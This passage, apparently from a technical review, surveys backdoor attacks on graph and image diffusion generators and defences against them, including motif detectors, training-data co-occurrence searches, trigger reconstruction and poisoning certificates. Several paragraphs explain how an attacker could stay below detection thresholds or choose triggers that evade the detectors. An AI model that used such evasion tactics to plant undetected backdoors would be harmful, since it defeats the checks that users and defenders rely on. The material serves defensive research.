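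The test used 100 clean runs for calibration, another 100 clean runs and 100 backdoored runs, all on QM9. When the trigger was O=C–F, checking single atoms caught every backdoored run, with 3% false alarms, because fluorine is rare in QM9. Checking motifs of two and three atoms also exposed this trigger. When the trigger was a pair of bonded nitrogens, checking single atoms caught only 1% of backdoored runs, while checking two-atom motifs caught all of them, with 6% false alarms.

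A made-up example shows why the motif's size matters. Suppose clean runs contain a nitrogen atom 70% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 30 points. A run that always contains one is only one standard deviation above average. But if clean runs contain two bonded nitrogens 5% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, a run that always contains the pair is 9.5 standard deviations above average.

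#### Why the attack leaves this evidence

The trigger stays intact throughout noising, so the network learns to keep it in place from the first generation step. This makes the attack succeed, but it also makes it detectable, because in a clean run a rare group of atoms usually becomes stable only towards the end.

An attacker could try to hide the trigger by choosing a common motif, but this would weaken the backdoor. If the trigger appeared by chance in 30% of ordinary starting graphs and the poisoning rate were 5%, only about 15% of the fully noised training graphs containing the trigger would be poisoned. An ideal model would therefore usually treat the trigger as ordinary noise.

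An attacker might also evade the detector by making the trigger change gradually during noising, or by choosing a target that differs from the trigger, so that no single motif lasts for the whole run. Wang and colleagues did not test the detector against an attacker who knew about it.

#### Using the detector in practice

A defender who doesn't know the trigger's size would have to check several motif sizes. With three sizes and a 5% false alarm rate for each, up to 15% of clean runs could be flagged. The actual rate can be higher, since 22% of clean runs raised a false alarm in one published test. One possible reason is that a motif absent from the calibration runs has a mean and standard deviation of zero, so even one appearance in a clean run would get an enormous score. This problem should grow with the size of the motifs and graphs. A 9-atom molecule has 84 sets of three atoms, while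 a 90-atom molecule has 117,480.

False alarms do less harm in a graph generator than in a classifier, because the user can discard a suspicious molecule and generate another. Calibrating the detector requires clean runs. A user who has only a suspect model could probably get these by starting the model from their own random noise.

Drawing the starting noise with trusted code is a simpler defence than running the detector. The attack requires control of that noise, so this should prevent the attacker from planting a trigger. The detector is most useful when the defender has to rely on someone else's sampling code but can still record the intermediate graphs.

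It doesn't transfer directly to BadGraph, because 3M-Diffusion's intermediate states are vectors and BadGraph's trigger is in the caption. Ye and colleagues instead tried to disrupt their backdoor by adding random noise to every generation step and to the final vector. The success rate fell by more than 10% only when the noise was nearly as large as the vector itself, and that much noise also severely damaged the model's ordinary output.

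### Searching the training data for linked text and subgraphs

A user who trains a text-guided generator on a downloaded dataset can look for the connection that BadGraph plants in it. Ye and colleagues split each molecule into the substructures that 3M-Diffusion's decoder uses, and each caption into fragments of one or more consecutive words. For every fragment $f$ and substructure $g$ that occur together, they compute two probabilities over the dataset and flag the pair if

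$$P(g\mid f) > 0.9 \quad\text{and}\quad P(g\mid f) - P(g\mid \text{no } f) > 0.5$$

The trigger easily passes both thresholds. The first probability is 1 because every caption with the trigger is paired with a thiirane ring, and the second is close to 0 because thiirane is rare elsewhere.

The defence then stops the decoder from generating the flagged substructure, in this case a ring. The decoder adds each substructure with a probability determined by its score, so setting the ring's score to minus infinity makes its probability zero. This reduced the attack success rate from 82% to 0% without retraining. For ordinary captions, similarity was 85.6%, compared with 86.3% for a clean model, while novelty and diversity rose by 6.3 and 5.3 points.

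The 0% result is almost guaranteed once the defender has identified and blocked the ring, because the decoder can no longer choose it. The model may still respond to the trigger in other ways, and the paper gives no quality figures for triggered captions after the repair. Blocking also prevents legitimate uses of the ring. This matters little for thiirane, but blocking a common ring such as thiophene would make the generator less useful. Removing the trigger from users' captions would avoid this problem.

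#### When the search could fail

Finding the right pair is harder, and Ye and colleagues tested this in only one setting: PubChem with 34% of the data poisoned, the bracketed word as the trigger and thiirane as the target. Chemical descriptions often name what a molecule contains, although Ye and colleagues argue that ordinary captions rarely correspond so strictly to particular substructures. One of their example captions describes "a member of indoles", and such molecules should contain the indole ring. A pair like this could pass both thresholds, and blocking it would remove something the generator is supposed to learn.

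Rare text can also cause false positives. If a fragment occurs in only one caption, every substructure in that molecule has $P(g\mid f) = 1$, and most would also pass the second threshold. Long fragments are nearly always unique, so the published rule would flag a huge number of benign pairs unless it also required a minimum number of occurrences. The repaired model still worked well, so the researchers presumably applied another filter that the paper doesn't describe.

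An attacker who knew the thresholds could easily stay below them. For every 1,000 poisoned pairs, they could add the trigger to 120 captions whose molecules they left unchanged. The ring would then accompany the trigger 89% of the time, just below the threshold, and a generator that learned the data perfectly would still produce it for 89% of triggered captions. Alternatively, the attacker could choose a target substructure that is already common. If it occurs in 60% of ordinary molecules, the difference between the probabilities can't exceed 0.4.

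The search also requires the training data, so it can't help someone who downloads only the finished model. Standardising captions can expose unusual symbols such as the raised dot, but Ye and colleagues note that an attacker can use ordinary words instead.

### Defences for image generators

Research on defending image diffusion models is further along, though still limited. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with nine attacks and four defences, explains that classifier defences can't be applied directly to diffusion models because these models work differently and have more varied targets.

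#### Checking the starting noise

In *DisDet*, Sui, Phan and colleagues (2024) check whether the values in the starting noise are distributed like ordinary Gaussian noise. This check caught 100% of the fixed triggers used in earlier attacks. They then designed a trigger that kept the noise almost Gaussian. It passed the check about 99.9% of the time and still produced the attacker's chosen picture 99.9% of the time. The motif detector for graphs has not been tested against a trigger designed to evade it.

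Such a check would also be less sensitive on small graphs. In a nine-atom molecule, a three-atom trigger fixes six of the starting graph's 45 values. Searching for unusual combinations of atoms and bonds would work better.

#### Reconstructing the trigger

*TERD* (Mo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs the trigger from the model. Near the end of noising, almost nothing remains of the attacker's target picture, so the defender can replace it with random values. The method then adjusts a candidate trigger until the model's error in predicting the noise is the same for different noise samples, as it should be for the real trigger. Mo and colleagues use the reconstructed trigger to recognise both triggered inputs and backdoored models, and report no missed backdoors or false alarms. The survey *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that attackers of image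 models must preserve the trigger's shift in the distribution at every step, a shift that such methods can detect. Persistence exposes a subgraph trigger in a similar way.

The adjustment relies on pixel values being continuous, so it would need changes to work with discrete node and edge types. For very small triggers, a defender could test every possible pattern. With four atom types and four edge types, there are 816 different three-atom patterns. The defender could plant each one in the starting noise, generate 100 molecules per pattern (about 82,000 in total), and look for patterns that gave unusual results. Four-atom triggers would require testing more than 40,000 patterns.

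#### Learning what normal generation looks like

The closest counterpart to the motif detector is NDDL, from *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It trains a small network on clean runs to predict how the text-to-image model's internal state will change from one step to the next, and flags a prompt when the prediction error is too large. Across five attacks on Stable Diffusion v1.5, it classified 96.8% to 99% of prompts correctly, compared with 89.3% to 99.3% for the best earlier method.

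NDDL works best in the middle of generation, when the trigger has begun to affect the image but normal changes are not yet large. It also finds the trigger by replacing each word of a suspicious prompt with a word with little meaning and checking whether the anomaly score falls. It exactly identified single-word triggers 98.8% of the time.

This approach could suit 3M-Diffusion, which also turns text into a vector through repeated denoising. Unlike Ye and colleagues' search, this approach would not need the training data. However, it would need some adaptation because it uses information from attention layers as well as from the vectors, and Li and colleagues found that its accuracy fell to 73.6% without the attention data.

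### Guarantees

No graph generator seems to have a certified guarantee against backdoors. Wang and colleagues leave provable defences to future work. Existing certificates for graph models, including those in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024), cover predictions rather than generated graphs. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) offers a more general method for models trained with standard optimisers, and this method might extend to generators. It assumes the attacker can change only a limited number of training examples, so it wouldn't cover an attacker who also alters the noising process, as in the attack on DiGress.

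*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) shows what a certificate for a generator could look like. Like PGNNCert for graph classifiers, the method has separately trained models vote, but each language model is trained on a different part of the data and the models vote on every token. A lead of at least $2k+1$ votes protects a token against changes to $k$ training examples.

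Certifying a whole text against poisoning is harder than certifying one label, because each token affects all the later ones and there are far too many possible texts to certify each separately. Ghitu and Wicker therefore distinguish between guaranteeing that the text stays exactly the same and guaranteeing that poisoning can't produce a particular harmful phrase. The second is the more natural goal for a graph generator, where many different molecules are acceptable but a certain group of atoms may not be.

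Voting would be harder with graph diffusion because the models would have to vote on every node and node pair at every step, and each result would affect the next step. A nine-atom molecule would take 22,500 votes over 500 steps. The models would also have to use the same random draws, or they would disagree even without an attack.

The number of poisoned examples is also an obstacle. At its lowest poisoning rate on PubChem, BadGraph poisons about 620 of the 6,912 pairs. The defender would need 1,241 models to certify even a unanimous vote against that many changes, and each model would be trained on only five or six pairs.

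When the defender can specify the unwanted subgraph, a simpler defense is to filter out every finished graph that contains it. This guarantees that the subgraph never reaches the user, whatever the attacker did during training.
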